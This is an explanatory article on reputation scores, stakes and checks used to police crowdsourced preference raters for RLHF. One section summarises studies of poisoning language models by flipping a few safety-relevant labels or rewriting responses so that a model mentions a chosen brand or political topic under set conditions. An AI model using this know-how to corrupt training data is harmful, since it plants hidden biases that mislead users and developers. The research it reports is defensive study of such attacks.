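# Reputation scores, stakes and penalties as incentives for crowdsourced human feedback

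## Preference labels and the raters who supply them

Companies that build chatbots pay people to compare two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. Each judgment is a preference label, and the people who supply them are raters (also called annotators, labelers or validators). Developers use the labels to train language models, which is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Most comparisons have no answer key, so it is hard for a buyer of labels to tell a thoughtful rater from one who clicks at random, and harder still to prove that a rater is careless. One type of remedy is to record each rater's past work and put something the rater values at risk, such as their standing on the platform or a deposit that they lose if a later check goes against them.

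### From a choice to a trained model

A rater reads a prompt, sometimes a whole conversation, and two candidate responses, then usually marks a preference on a scale. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from Anthropic's early work on Claude, that has no tie and so makes the rater favor one response. Most developers then discard the gradations and keep only which response the rater preferred. They collect comparisons because people can tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write it themselves.

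The developer next fits a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The usual bridge between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers the first response to the second is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

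The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the first response scores 2.0 and the second 1.0, the probability that a rater picks the first is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If a rater picks the second response, which had a probability of only 0.27, training narrows the gap. That label pushes the scores about 2.7 times as hard as the opposite label would have pushed them the other way, whether the rater made a mistake, lied or has unusual taste.

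The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs.

### How much training still depends on raters

Developers no longer need a person for every judgment. A program can check a mathematical answer or run code against tests, and automatic rewards have replaced much of the human judgment in those areas. In *Lecture 8* of his course, Lambert reserves preferences for questions with no right answer, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder. Another AI model can make even those comparisons, and many teams new to RLHF use one because human data is expensive. Lambert's example of a *small* contract costs about $500,000, and the buyer expects to discard a good part of the early batches.

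Developers still use human comparisons, though. In the textbook chapter, Lambert writes that professional workforces generate the datasets for the most popular language models, and that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Deposits and reputation points seem most natural for an open crowd that anyone can join from a laptop, rather than a professional workforce hired through a vendor. There is also a market for the public's comparisons. Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers, claims to have reached annualized revenue of roughly $100 million in 2026, about eight months after it began selling comparison tests to companies. That revenue comes from evaluation, not training.

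### Why the labels are hard to police

Preference labels have no fact to be checked against, unlike labels that say whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the true quantity as the share of the population that prefers one response to the other, and one honest label as a single draw from that population. If 70% of people prefer response A, about three in ten honest raters will choose B, and a checker who marks their labels as errors punishes them for reporting accurately.

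Measured agreement on preference labels is low. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people recruited through Prolific compare responses from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. Their choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with their raters only 63% of the time.

A small experiment by Wu suggests that a plausible written reason for a choice is poor evidence that a rater was paying attention. On four trials per person, Wu secretly showed participants the response they had rejected, labeled as their selection, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed in 9% of the 200 cases. In the rest, they mostly explained a choice they had not made, and these explanations were no shorter than genuine ones and took no longer to write.

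Developers also have to wait to see how labels affect the model. They train on a mixture of many people's labels and judge the finished model on dozens of measures, so Liu and colleagues call the model's performance an "aggregate, delayed, and noisy proxy" for any one rater's effort. In the contracts that Lambert describes, deliveries run for about six weeks and buyers hope to see an improvement by the fourth or fifth. By then, one rater's 500 guesses among the first week's 100,000 labels will have no visible effect.

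A platform could instead search the dataset for suspicious labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this in simulation by reversing 5% or 10% of labels, all on clear-cut comparisons, as a stray click might. Two existing detection methods found nearly every reversal, but only 30–37% of the labels flagged by one method, and 18–22% of those flagged by the other, were actually false. A platform that fined raters based on these flags would mostly fine them for correct labels, even when the errors were all on easy pairs.

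The same difficulty undermines estimates of how bad existing data is. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 38.97% of HH-RLHF labels are noisy, while Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, cite 20–30% for the same dataset. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a more practical test, in which its researchers reversed the quarter of HH-RLHF labels that a model flagged as wrong. A language model trained on the altered data beat its starting point more often than one trained on the original data. Many of the reversed labels were therefore bad for training, but the test doesn't show whether they misreported what the raters thought, which is what matters when raters' pay depends on their labels.

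### What different bad raters want

A careless rater wants to save effort. Liu and colleagues model this rater as attending to a comparison with probability η and otherwise flipping a coin. If the population prefers the first response with probability p, the rater picks it with probability ηp + (1 − η)/2. With p = 0.8 and attention on half the tasks, that probability is 0.65, so the label still carries information, but less than it would with full attention. Raters can also behave this way without ill will, because they are tired or lack expertise.

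Careless raters often follow a shortcut, such as always choosing the longer response, which biases their errors in one direction. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* simulates errors tied to an irrelevant feature. These errors had little effect on the direction of the learned preferences when the features had a symmetric distribution, but distorted it when the distribution was skewed. With 40% of labels reversed in the skewed case, none of the methods tested recovered the correct direction.

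An influence-seeking rater cares more about shaping the finished model than about pay. This rater may read every word, but misreports to pull the model's behavior closer to what they think it should be, for instance by overstating a mild preference. In a 2024 model by Hao and Duan, raters distort the preference probabilities they report to sway the company's aggregate, while the company tries to learn which rater is most accurate. Liu and colleagues contrast these raters with their own coin-flipping rater.

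An adversarial rater wants to damage the data or the model, on their own behalf or someone else's. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) lists particular demographic groups, political entities and unscientific views as things hostile feedback might teach a reward model to favour. A rater who sincerely holds such views is influence-seeking rather than adversarial, but their labels would look identical.

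### What random errors do

Researchers usually study carelessness by taking an existing dataset, reversing some labels at random and training on the result. Wu did this with reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters and measured the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved this gap for the smaller model, and reversing 32.6% halved it for the larger one. Raters who guess are right half the time, so they would have to guess on roughly a third of all labels for the smaller model, or two thirds for the larger one, to do the same harm.

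The damage from reversed labels can be hard to see. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered Wu's accuracy measure by only 0.9 percentage points, too small a drop to cause concern. Wu also used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, yet the reward model's own scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

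Wrong labels can reduce a reward model's accuracy more when the original data is cleaner. Zhang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on three datasets and tested it on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons for reward models. With Skywork, a carefully curated dataset, accuracy fell from 83.85% to 69.41% when they reversed 20% of the labels, and to 60.60% when they reversed 40%. With HH-RLHF, reversing 40% lowered accuracy only from 66.53% to 64.42%. Noise already in HH-RLHF may explain the smaller drop, though the two datasets also differ in other ways.

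Replacing labels with random ones reduces accuracy less than reversing them, because many of the random labels happen to be right. It is also closer to what happens when some people in a crowd guess. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing a quarter of the labels lowered RewardBench accuracy from 0.843 to 0.804, and replacing half lowered it to 0.757.

The evidence is mixed for models trained directly on preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that 20% label noise slightly lowered a DPO-trained model's win rate on helpfulness, from 86.0% to 83.5%. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports much steeper declines, but in its experiments the chance of a reversed label depended on the content of the pair, which is probably closer to how people make mistakes.

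### What a few chosen errors do

Percentages like these are a poor guide to deliberate harm. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed a small share of the labels in a set of about 102,000 pairs, chosen either at random or for their bearing on safety. They then trained reward models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on the pairs and measured accuracy on safety comparisons and on ordinary chat.

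| Labels reversed | Safety accuracy, 1B / 3B (%) | Chat accuracy, 1B / 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 / 94.9 | 89.4 / 89.1 |
| 5%, at random | 92.8 / 93.9 | 84.1 / 84.6 |
| 0.5%, selected | 83.1 / 86.9 | 89.1 / 90.8 |
| 5%, selected | 71.8 / 75.1 | 91.3 / 90.5 |

Half a percent is about 500 labels, which one busy rater could supply. A developer who looked only at chat would see nothing wrong. But Shi and colleagues chose the labels with access to the whole dataset and the internals of a trained reward model, which no rater has. Their results show how much can depend on a few labels. A rater who sees only the pairs the platform assigns would do worse, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

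In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran a wider test on 22 language models, altering 3–5% of the training pairs. In one part, they tried to make each model mention a chosen brand or political topic under certain conditions. Averaged over four such targets, the rate of mentions rose by less than one percentage point in the most resistant model and by about 82 in the most susceptible. The effect grew with the share of altered pairs, and larger models were not reliably safer. For this part of the test, they rewrote responses, which a rater who only chooses between responses cannot do.

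Theory suggests the same. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) compares two earlier results. One is a proof that an attacker who adds false pairs may need a great many of them. The other is a method by which an attacker who reverses existing labels, as raters are able to do, can succeed with a small, well-chosen set.

In Wu's experiments, reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing those on the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Honest raters also disagree most on close calls, so the false labels that did the most harm in this experiment are the ones a rater could most easily defend.

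### Putting something at risk

A reputation score is a number computed from a rater's past work that affects their later influence, access to tasks or pay. The inputs might include gold questions, which have an answer fixed in advance, or self-consistency checks, in which the rater sees the same pair twice. A stake is money, tokens or reputation points that the rater puts at risk before doing the work. Slashing means taking away part or all of the stake after someone judges the work bad or the work fails a test set by a rule.

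"Reputation staking" can mean two arrangements. In one, raters stake their reputation points. A rater with 800 points risks 100 of them on a batch, and after a bad verdict has 700 left and may lose access to better-paid tasks. In the other, raters deposit money on terms that depend on their score. A newcomer might have to deposit $50, while someone with a long clean record deposits $10. A newcomer with no savings can take part in the points version but may be shut out of the deposit version.

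How well these incentives deter misreporting depends on the rater's motive. A careless rater saves a few minutes per task by guessing, so a modest penalty is enough if checks catch guessing often enough. Some influence-seeking raters will pay a fine to have their say. Losing weight in the aggregate deters them more, but only if their score actually falls when they misreport. An adversarial rater who is paid by someone else can treat the deposit as an expense. To stop such a rater, the platform would need a stake larger than the damage is worth to them, and it has no way of knowing that amount. Honest raters have to put up the same stake as everyone else and are checked on judgments where people in Wu's sample matched the recorded answer 56% of the time.

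## Checking a rater when there is no correct answer

A platform has to test a rater's work before it can compute a reputation score or take away part of a stake. It can mix in questions with known answers, have an expert review the labels, compare raters with one another, or show a rater the same pair twice. A newer method is to pair a strong model's response with a weak model's and count how often the rater prefers the strong model's. All of these checks miss some bad raters, though not always the same ones.

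### Gold questions

A gold question has to look like any other comparison, and the platform checks whether the rater gives the expected answer. Suitable pairs are hard to find for preference labels, because honest raters disagree on so many pairs and a gold question needs one where nearly everybody would give the same answer.

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, a follow-up to *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) use a reward model to find pairs of responses that can serve as gold questions. The model estimates the probability that people prefer the first response, and the researchers keep the pairs for which this probability is furthest from one half. On most of the six datasets they tested, the model's choice matched the existing label for more than 90% of the pairs in the most certain tenth. Experts can then remove any pairs that still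 look doubtful. The researchers recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions.

That range fits the annotator model of Liu and colleagues, in which a rater attends to a pair with probability η and otherwise guesses at random with even odds. Suppose 98% of people would choose the gold answer. A fully attentive rater then gets it right 98% of the time, a rater who attends to four pairs in five gets it right 88% of the time, and a pure guesser gets it right 50% of the time. Ten gold questions are almost certainly enough to identify the guesser. Telling the first two raters apart takes about 60 if the chance of failing the fully attentive rater and the chance of passing the less attentive one are to total roughly 10%.

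Gold questions cost money because the platform pays for answers it already has. In *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021), two of the six items in every task were gold. The researchers estimated the most tasks that one worker would do, then set aside 45 of the 385 references in each language as gold, enough for 22 tasks without a repeat. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) cites a lighter rule of thumb, which sets the number of gold questions at the square root of the number of labels a worker supplies, or about 32 for 1,000 labels. That rule comes from tasks such as estimating a product's price, which have a correct numerical answer.

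Someone also has to produce the answers that raters are checked against. *Telepresence Video Quality Assessment* (2022) had no reliable ratings of similar videos to borrow, so it ran a pilot on 90 videos, picked five that covered a wide range of quality, and mixed those into the later sessions to find unreliable viewers.

Easy gold questions don't catch raters who can tell easy pairs from hard ones. A careless rater can skim, click on the obviously better response when there is one, and guess on the rest. An influence-seeking or adversarial rater can answer the obvious pairs honestly and misreport on the close ones, where reversed labels did the most damage in Wu's experiments. If the gold questions are chosen with a reward model that is biased towards longer responses, the gold answers will have the same bias, and a rater who always picks the longer response will also do well on them.

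### How raters spot gold questions

Gold questions stop working once raters can recognize them, and raters usually recognize them because they repeat. A platform may need only one label for an ordinary pair, but it shows a gold pair to many raters. If two raters compare the pairs they saw and find one in common, it is quite possibly a gold pair. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers can collectively identify the gold questions when a large batch contains only a few. A single rater can also identify a gold question if the pool is so small that the same one appears twice.

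Raters can recognize some checks by their wording. Survey researchers often use an instructed question, which tells the respondent what to answer ("Please select the first option"). Liu, Cai and colleagues compared these with gold questions chosen by their reward-model method, in an experiment with 90 raters on Prolific. They split the raters into those who got every check right and those who missed at least one, then compared the two groups' accuracy on the remaining pairs. The gap was larger with the gold questions. This supports the claim that gold questions are better at separating accurate raters from inaccurate ones, but not the researchers' conclusion that they influence behavior more strongly. Someone who reads the pairs will do well on both the checks and the other questions, whether or not the checks made them read.

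The obvious remedy is a bigger pool of gold questions, replaced often and drawn from the same source as the ordinary pairs. Writing gold questions by hand is slow, so some platforms generate them by program. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe this as a way to get more questions without higher costs. For preference labels, a program could spoil a good response, for example by cutting a step from an argument, but raters might learn to recognize the spoiled responses.

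A platform can also make its checks open by using *visible gold*, which means telling workers right away whether they got a check right. Hettiachchi and colleagues tested five ways of improving work on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers drew boxes around faces in photographs. The methods included extra pay for harder images and bonuses at the end, but only visible gold helped. A version that added warnings, bonuses and more frequent checks for weaker workers raised accuracy by 7.5% over the baseline. Because preference labels don't have a correct answer the way a box around a face does, feedback on them would partly teach raters the developer's taste, and the developer would then be paying raters to repeat its own preferences.

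### Expert review

The platform can have an expert judge a random sample of the pairs a rater has already labeled, instead of planting questions. The rater can't spot which pairs will be checked, because the platform can choose them after the work is done. However, this takes up the expert's time. *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) lists cost and the scale of crowdsourcing as the limits on manual inspection. Preference labels are even harder to check this way because experts often disagree with good raters.

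Liu and colleagues work out how often. Let p be the share of the population that prefers the first response, and p_e the probability that the expert picks it. The rater picks the first response with probability 1/2 + η(p − 1/2), which is just a rearrangement of the coin-flipping model. Rater and expert agree if both pick the first response or both pick the second. Adding those two cases gives

$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1}{2} + 2\eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \frac{1}{2}\right) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}$$

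where c = 4(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2). Averaged over the dataset, c measures how much the check reveals about effort. Take a pair on which 70% of people prefer the first response and the expert is as likely as anyone to do so. Then c is 0.16, and a fully attentive rater agrees with the expert 58% of the time, against 50% for a rater who never reads anything.

Liu and colleagues then ask how many labels an expert must inspect to tell a good rater from one who is slacking. They prove a lower bound on the sum of two error rates, the rate of failing the good rater and the rate of passing the slacker. To calculate the bound, they estimate p on four preference datasets, using scores from human raters, GPT-4 or reward models. On three of them (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), the expert must inspect 100 to 500 labels to bring the errors down to a reasonable level. The fourth, Skywork, requires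 far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner. These results come from applying a model to existing data, without testing the method on raters.

A weekly review of a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week would mean inspecting a few hundred of them. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that can afford this could have the experts do the labeling, and would then need some way to check the experts. The number of inspections needed is probably even higher, because their bound allows for a test that uses the exact share of people who prefer each response, while an actual expert has only one opinion per pair.

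With a smaller sample, expert review catches few raters except those who guess on nearly everything. An influence-seeking rater who misreports on close pairs looks like someone who disagrees with the expert. A rater who always picks the longer response may score higher than honest raters. If the expert prefers the longer response on 60% of pairs, this rater agrees with the expert 60% of the time, slightly more often than the attentive rater in the 70/30 example.

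### Agreement with other raters

A platform that can't afford experts can compare raters with each other. It gives the same pair to several people and records how often each rater agrees with the others. This requires extra labels, but unlike answers to gold questions, those labels add information about the pair as well as the rater.

Agreement with other raters is a weaker check than agreement with experts, because the other raters may be careless too. In the agreement formula, the second rater's attention multiplies the first's. On a 70/30 pair, two fully attentive raters agree 58% of the time. If one of them attends to only half the pairs and guesses on the rest, agreement drops to 54%, which lowers the careful rater's score as well. Comparing each rater with the majority of five others helps a bit, but even when all six are fully attentive, a rater matches the majority on only 63% of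 such pairs.

Raw agreement can also mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Two people who each say "yes" at random nine times in ten will agree 82% of the time. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) reviews how lopsided labels and missing data affect the many corrections statisticians have proposed. A platform can largely prevent lopsided preference labels by shuffling which response appears first, but it will still have missing data because each rater sees only a small part of the dataset.

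*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports how often people agreed on whether online posts expressed stigma. Agreement was 66% over all items, but it fell to 39% in a round with a new annotator. The new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The new annotator may have been careless or may have had a broader idea of stigma, and the agreement scores would look much the same either way.

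When a check measures agreement with other raters, those who share the majority's habits pass most easily. If most raters pick the longer response to save time, a rater who reads both will look like the outlier. Raters can also stop reporting their own preferences and guess what others will say, and this becomes more tempting when the platform pays for agreement.

### Showing the same pair twice

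A self-consistency check shows a rater the same pair twice and tests only whether the two labels match, so it avoids comparing people with different tastes. Each repeat requires one extra label and no expert time.

Liu and colleagues extend their model to cover this. When raters guess, their two labels match half the time. Attentive raters can also change their minds, so the model has them match with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ would be zero for somebody with perfectly stable preferences. Putting the two cases together,

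$$P(\text{match}) = \eta\left(1 - \frac{\delta}{2}\right) + \frac{1 - \eta}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

This has the same form as the expert formula, with 1 − δ in place of c. Repeats are therefore more informative than expert review whenever 1 − δ is larger than the average c, meaning that an attentive rater agrees with their own earlier answer more often than with the expert.

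In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that repeats produced fewer errors than expert review over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on PKU-SafeRLHF, where most pairs are close. They compared the repeats with the lowest error expert review could achieve, so the comparison, if anything, favored the experts. They report the result as curves and give no count of repeats, but the formulas allow an estimate. The table shows how many pairs a platform must check to tell a fully attentive rater from one who attends to 80% of pairs, with the two error rates again adding up to about 10%. The first row uses the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their raters, assuming those raters were fully attentive.

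| Check | Expected agreement, full attention | Expected agreement, 80% attention | Pairs to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review, agreement as at Anthropic | 63% | 60.4% | about 3,800 |
| Expert review, only pairs that split people 95 to 5 | 90.5% | 82.4% | about 190 |
| Repeats, attentive raters match 99% of the time | 99% | 89.2% | about 50 |
| Repeats, attentive raters match 90% of the time | 90% | 82% | about 200 |
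| Repeats, attentive raters match 80% of the time | 80% | 74% | about 530 |

How well this check works depends on how consistent honest raters are. Liu and colleagues mostly set δ to 0.02, which corresponds to the 99% row, and tried values up to 0.20. There is little evidence from human raters. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labeled examples of a rhetorical device in research papers, with "annoying" as one of the options. On 80 hidden repeats, one annotator kept the same label 61 times (76%) and the other 67 times (84%). They weren't judging preference pairs and had more than two labels to choose from, so the figures don't carry over directly, but they suggest that 99% is optimistic for matters of taste.

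A platform that guesses δ wrongly will also misjudge raters. A rater who matches on 80% of repeats could be fully attentive but often change their mind, or could be very steady but read only three pairs in five, and the repeats can't show which. Honest raters also probably change their minds more often on close pairs, but the model uses a single δ for every pair.

### Consistent but wrong

The coin-flipping model leaves out careless raters who follow a shortcut. Someone who always picks the longer response will give the same answer on every repeat and score 100%, higher than the honest raters in any row of the table. The check can detect random answers but not a consistent bias. If a bonus depends on this score, following a shortcut becomes the quickest and safest way to earn it.

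A platform can catch some shortcuts by swapping the two responses the second time it shows a pair. A rater who always clicks on the left will then contradict themselves every time. A rater who always picks the longer response is harder to catch, because swapping the responses doesn't change which one is longer. To catch that rater, the platform needs gold questions in which the longer response is plainly worse.

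Influence-seeking and adversarial raters pass consistency checks for a similar reason. A rater who favors one political party's talking points in every comparison is at least as consistent as one who weighs each response on its merits, because the first only has to follow a rule, which is easier to remember than a judgment. A careful cheat could also keep a record of earlier answers.

A rater can also be consistent by letting an AI model do the work. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compared an expert's readings of three Sumerian myths, made months apart, with repeated readings by AI models. The expert divided each text in mostly the same places both times but labelled the parts differently. The models' readings varied less between runs. Shvets suggests that overly stable labels may be a sign that a model produced them. The study covered only one person and three texts, so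 it's a weak basis for accusing anyone, but it does suggest that platforms should look more closely at raters who never change their minds, as well as those who always do.

### Pairs from a strong and a weak model

None of the checks so far works well for ordinary chatbot users. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to their own question and asks which is better. OpenAI doesn't choose the question, so it can't plant gold questions, and it can't reasonably ask the user to repeat the comparison. Experts would have to review a different prompt every time.

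Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with different models, one of which is known to be better. An attentive user should prefer the better model's answer more often than not, and a user who clicks at random will choose it half the time. Write μ for the average probability that people prefer the stronger model's answer. A user with attentiveness η then picks it with probability

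$$P(\text{picks stronger model}) = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

The check uses only how often each user picked the stronger model. An algorithm starts with a rough guess of how attentiveness varies among users, estimates each user's attentiveness from their choices, revises the guess to fit those estimates, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Cai and Li prove that the estimates approach the true values as the numbers of users and labels grow, assuming μ is known and the same for everyone. Without some knowledge of μ, the problem has no unique answer. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or attentive to one comparison in five with μ at 1. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of pairs to estimate μ.

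They tested the method in simulation, with 400 artificial users who each labeled 50 pairs. A reward model supplied the "attentive" choices and a coin flip the others. Cai and Li dropped the fifth of users who seemed least attentive, trained a language model on the remaining labels with DPO, and measured how often its responses beat those of the original model. Across two datasets and two mixes of users, filtering raised this win rate by between 1 and 6 percentage points, even though it left less data to train on. They also varied the gap between the models that wrote the responses:

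| Models that wrote the responses | μ | Win rate, all users | Win rate, filtered | Win rate, filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and itself | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The last row matches the formula, since comparing two equal models gives no information about who is paying attention. A wide gap between the models makes careless users easier to find. Telling full attention from 80% attention takes about 60 labels per user when μ is 0.98 and about 950 when it is 0.74. But a wide gap also fills the dataset with weak responses that are less useful for training, and Cai and Li judge the middle pair the best compromise. It also means that users who asked a real question get a poor answer alongside the good one.

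Like repeated pairs, this method has the weakness of assuming that bad raters answer at random. If the stronger model tends to write longer answers, a rater who always picks the longer one will seem highly attentive. A rater who misreports deliberately can also pass without knowing much about the check, because only the total matters and false labels that favor the stronger model cancel out false labels against it. Someone who misreports only on one topic, where the two models win about equally often, would leave their score almost unchanged.

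## Turning a rater's record into influence, access and pay

The platform has to combine a rater's passes and failures on checks into a score, which it can then use to decide how much the rater's labels count, which tasks they may take and how much they earn. The scoring formula determines how long a run of failures affects the score and how many passes it takes to offset them.

### How quickly a score forgives

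The most familiar score is a running average. In the Beta model, a rater with s passes and f failures has the score

$$R = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

With the added numbers, a newcomer starts at 0.5, and one early result can't move the score to 0 or 1. Every check counts equally, however old it is.

An exponential moving average gives recent checks more weight. After each check, the platform moves the score a fixed fraction λ of the way towards the latest result x, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

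$$R_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)R_t + \lambda x_t$$

With multiplicative weights, the platform multiplies the rater's weight by a number that depends on their latest loss ℓ, which is 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure (or something in between, if the check allows it):

$$w_{t+1} = w_t(1 - \alpha \ell_t)$$

In this example, a rater passes eight checks, fails two and then passes ten more, with λ and α both at 0.2. The first two scores start at 0.5 and the weight starts at 1.

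| Rule | After 8 passes | After 2 failures | After 10 more passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta model | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Moving average | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Multiplicative weight | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The moving average drops much further than the Beta score but returns to its old level after eight passes, while the Beta score needs 18. The multiplicative weight never recovers, because a pass doesn't raise it. The rater's *share* of the total weight can recover, though, as other raters fail checks. If the others fail one check in ten, they will average two failures each by the twentieth check, and this rater will be level with them again.

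Under the Beta model, a long record also reduces the effect of new failures. After 198 passes, two failures lower the score only from 0.995 to 0.985. This is fair to a reliable veteran, but it also protects the score of one who has stopped trying.

A score that recovers quickly after mistakes is also noisy. A moving average with λ = 0.2 is about as noisy as a plain average of nine checks. If an honest rater agrees with an expert 63% of the time, as Anthropic's raters did with its researchers, their score will typically stray 16 points either side of 63%. Telling full attention from 80% attention takes about 3,800 pairs. A moving average as steady as a plain average of that many pairs would need a λ of roughly 0.0005, and a rater would then need about 1,300 perfect checks to regain half of any drop in their score.

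A platform can also add and subtract points, with a cap on the total. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a capped weight for annotators who vote on whether a product is in the right category. Everyone starts with the same weight, which changes according to whether they agree with the weighted consensus and stays the same if they abstain. The weight of anyone who agrees more often than not drifts up to the cap and stays near it. A rule like this can remove the influence of raters who usually disagree with the consensus, but it barely distinguishes between the rest. If each agreement adds one point and each disagreement subtracts one, a rater who agrees 60% of the time ends up, on average, two points below the cap, and one who agrees 95% of the time ends up almost exactly at it. With a cap of 20, their votes count nearly the same.

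### Weights that reward honest probabilities

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use multiplicative weights against influence-seeking raters. In each round, which might last a week, every rater sees the same m pairs of responses and reports a probability that the first response in each pair is better. The platform averages these reports using the raters' current weights and trains the model on the result. It later learns from customers' experience which response was actually better, and updates each weight:

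$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t\left(1 - \alpha\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\hat p_{ij} - o_j\right)^2\right)$$

Here p̂ is rater i's report on pair j, and o is 1 if the first response turned out better and 0 if it didn't. All weights start at 1 and can only fall, so the raters whose weights fall slowest gain a larger share of the influence.

The formula uses squared error because it makes the honest probability the best report. Suppose a rater believes there is a 70% chance that the first response is better, and reports q. Their expected squared error is

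$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2 = (q-0.7)^2 + 0.21$$

This is smallest when q is 0.7. A loss with this property is called *proper*. Absolute error isn't proper, because the same rater would expect an error of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 from claiming to be certain, and would therefore exaggerate.

Simple scoring tables can have the same fault. A follow-up paper, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), gives the example of a platform that awards a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and nothing otherwise. A rater who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting it honestly and 0.6 from reporting 0.8.

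Hao and Duan recommend a step size that depends on the number of raters N and the number of rounds T:

$$\alpha = \frac{2}{3}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{T}}$$

With 5 raters and 100 rounds, α is about 0.12. A rater whose mean squared error is 0.10 ends with a weight of about 0.30. A rater who answers "50–50" to everything has an error of 0.25 and ends with a weight of about 0.05. If one rater with an error of 0.10 works alongside four who always answer "50–50", the accurate rater's share of the total weight rises from 20% to about 61% over the 100 rounds. At one round a week, 100 rounds take nearly two years.

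### What the regret bound promises

Hao and Duan judge the platform by its *regret*, which is its total squared error minus that of the single rater who turned out to be most accurate. They prove that, in their model, regret under the weighted rule is at most

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}$$

This grows with the square root of T, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero. Under plain averaging, they prove regret can grow in proportion to T, in which case the platform never catches up with its best rater.

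The bound is weak over a realistic period. For 5 raters and 100 rounds, it is about 27, or 0.27 per round. A platform that ignored its raters and recorded "50–50" for every pair would have an error of 0.25 per round, which is already below the bound. The bound falls to 0.027 per round after 10,000 rounds, which would take 192 years at one round a week. The rule may do much better than its bound, and a platform could use shorter rounds if customers' verdicts came in quickly enough.

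The proof for plain averaging also uses an extreme case, in which one rater is always right and the others are so wrong that the average has a squared error of at least one half in every round. In an ordinary crowd, people's errors partly cancel, so a plain average can be more accurate than the best rater.

Hao and Duan's 2024 simulations used Reddit posts as prompts, but a computer drew both the raters' preferences and the "correct" answers at random. The rule sorted five simulated raters by accuracy over 100 rounds. With 100 raters, its regret per round fell as the number of rounds grew, while the regret from plain averaging and from taking the median report did not. No person decided what to report, so the simulations give some evidence about the averaging but none about whether the incentive works on people.

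### Where the model departs from preference labels

The rule needs an outcome to compare each report with, and a preference has no obvious outcome. In 2024 Hao and Duan assumed that customers' experience would provide one. Their 2026 paper applies the same rule to questions with verifiable answers, such as whether a road was congested between 5:20 and 5:40 p.m. The platform can check these answers against data from California's network of nearly 40,000 road sensors once the data is released. Hao and Duan write that this kind of verification is unavailable in generic crowdsourcing such as Mechanical Turk. They also prove that a common substitute, in which the platform estimates both the right answers and the raters' reliability from the labels alone, doesn't make honest reporting a rater's best strategy, because a rater can gain influence by siding with the majority.

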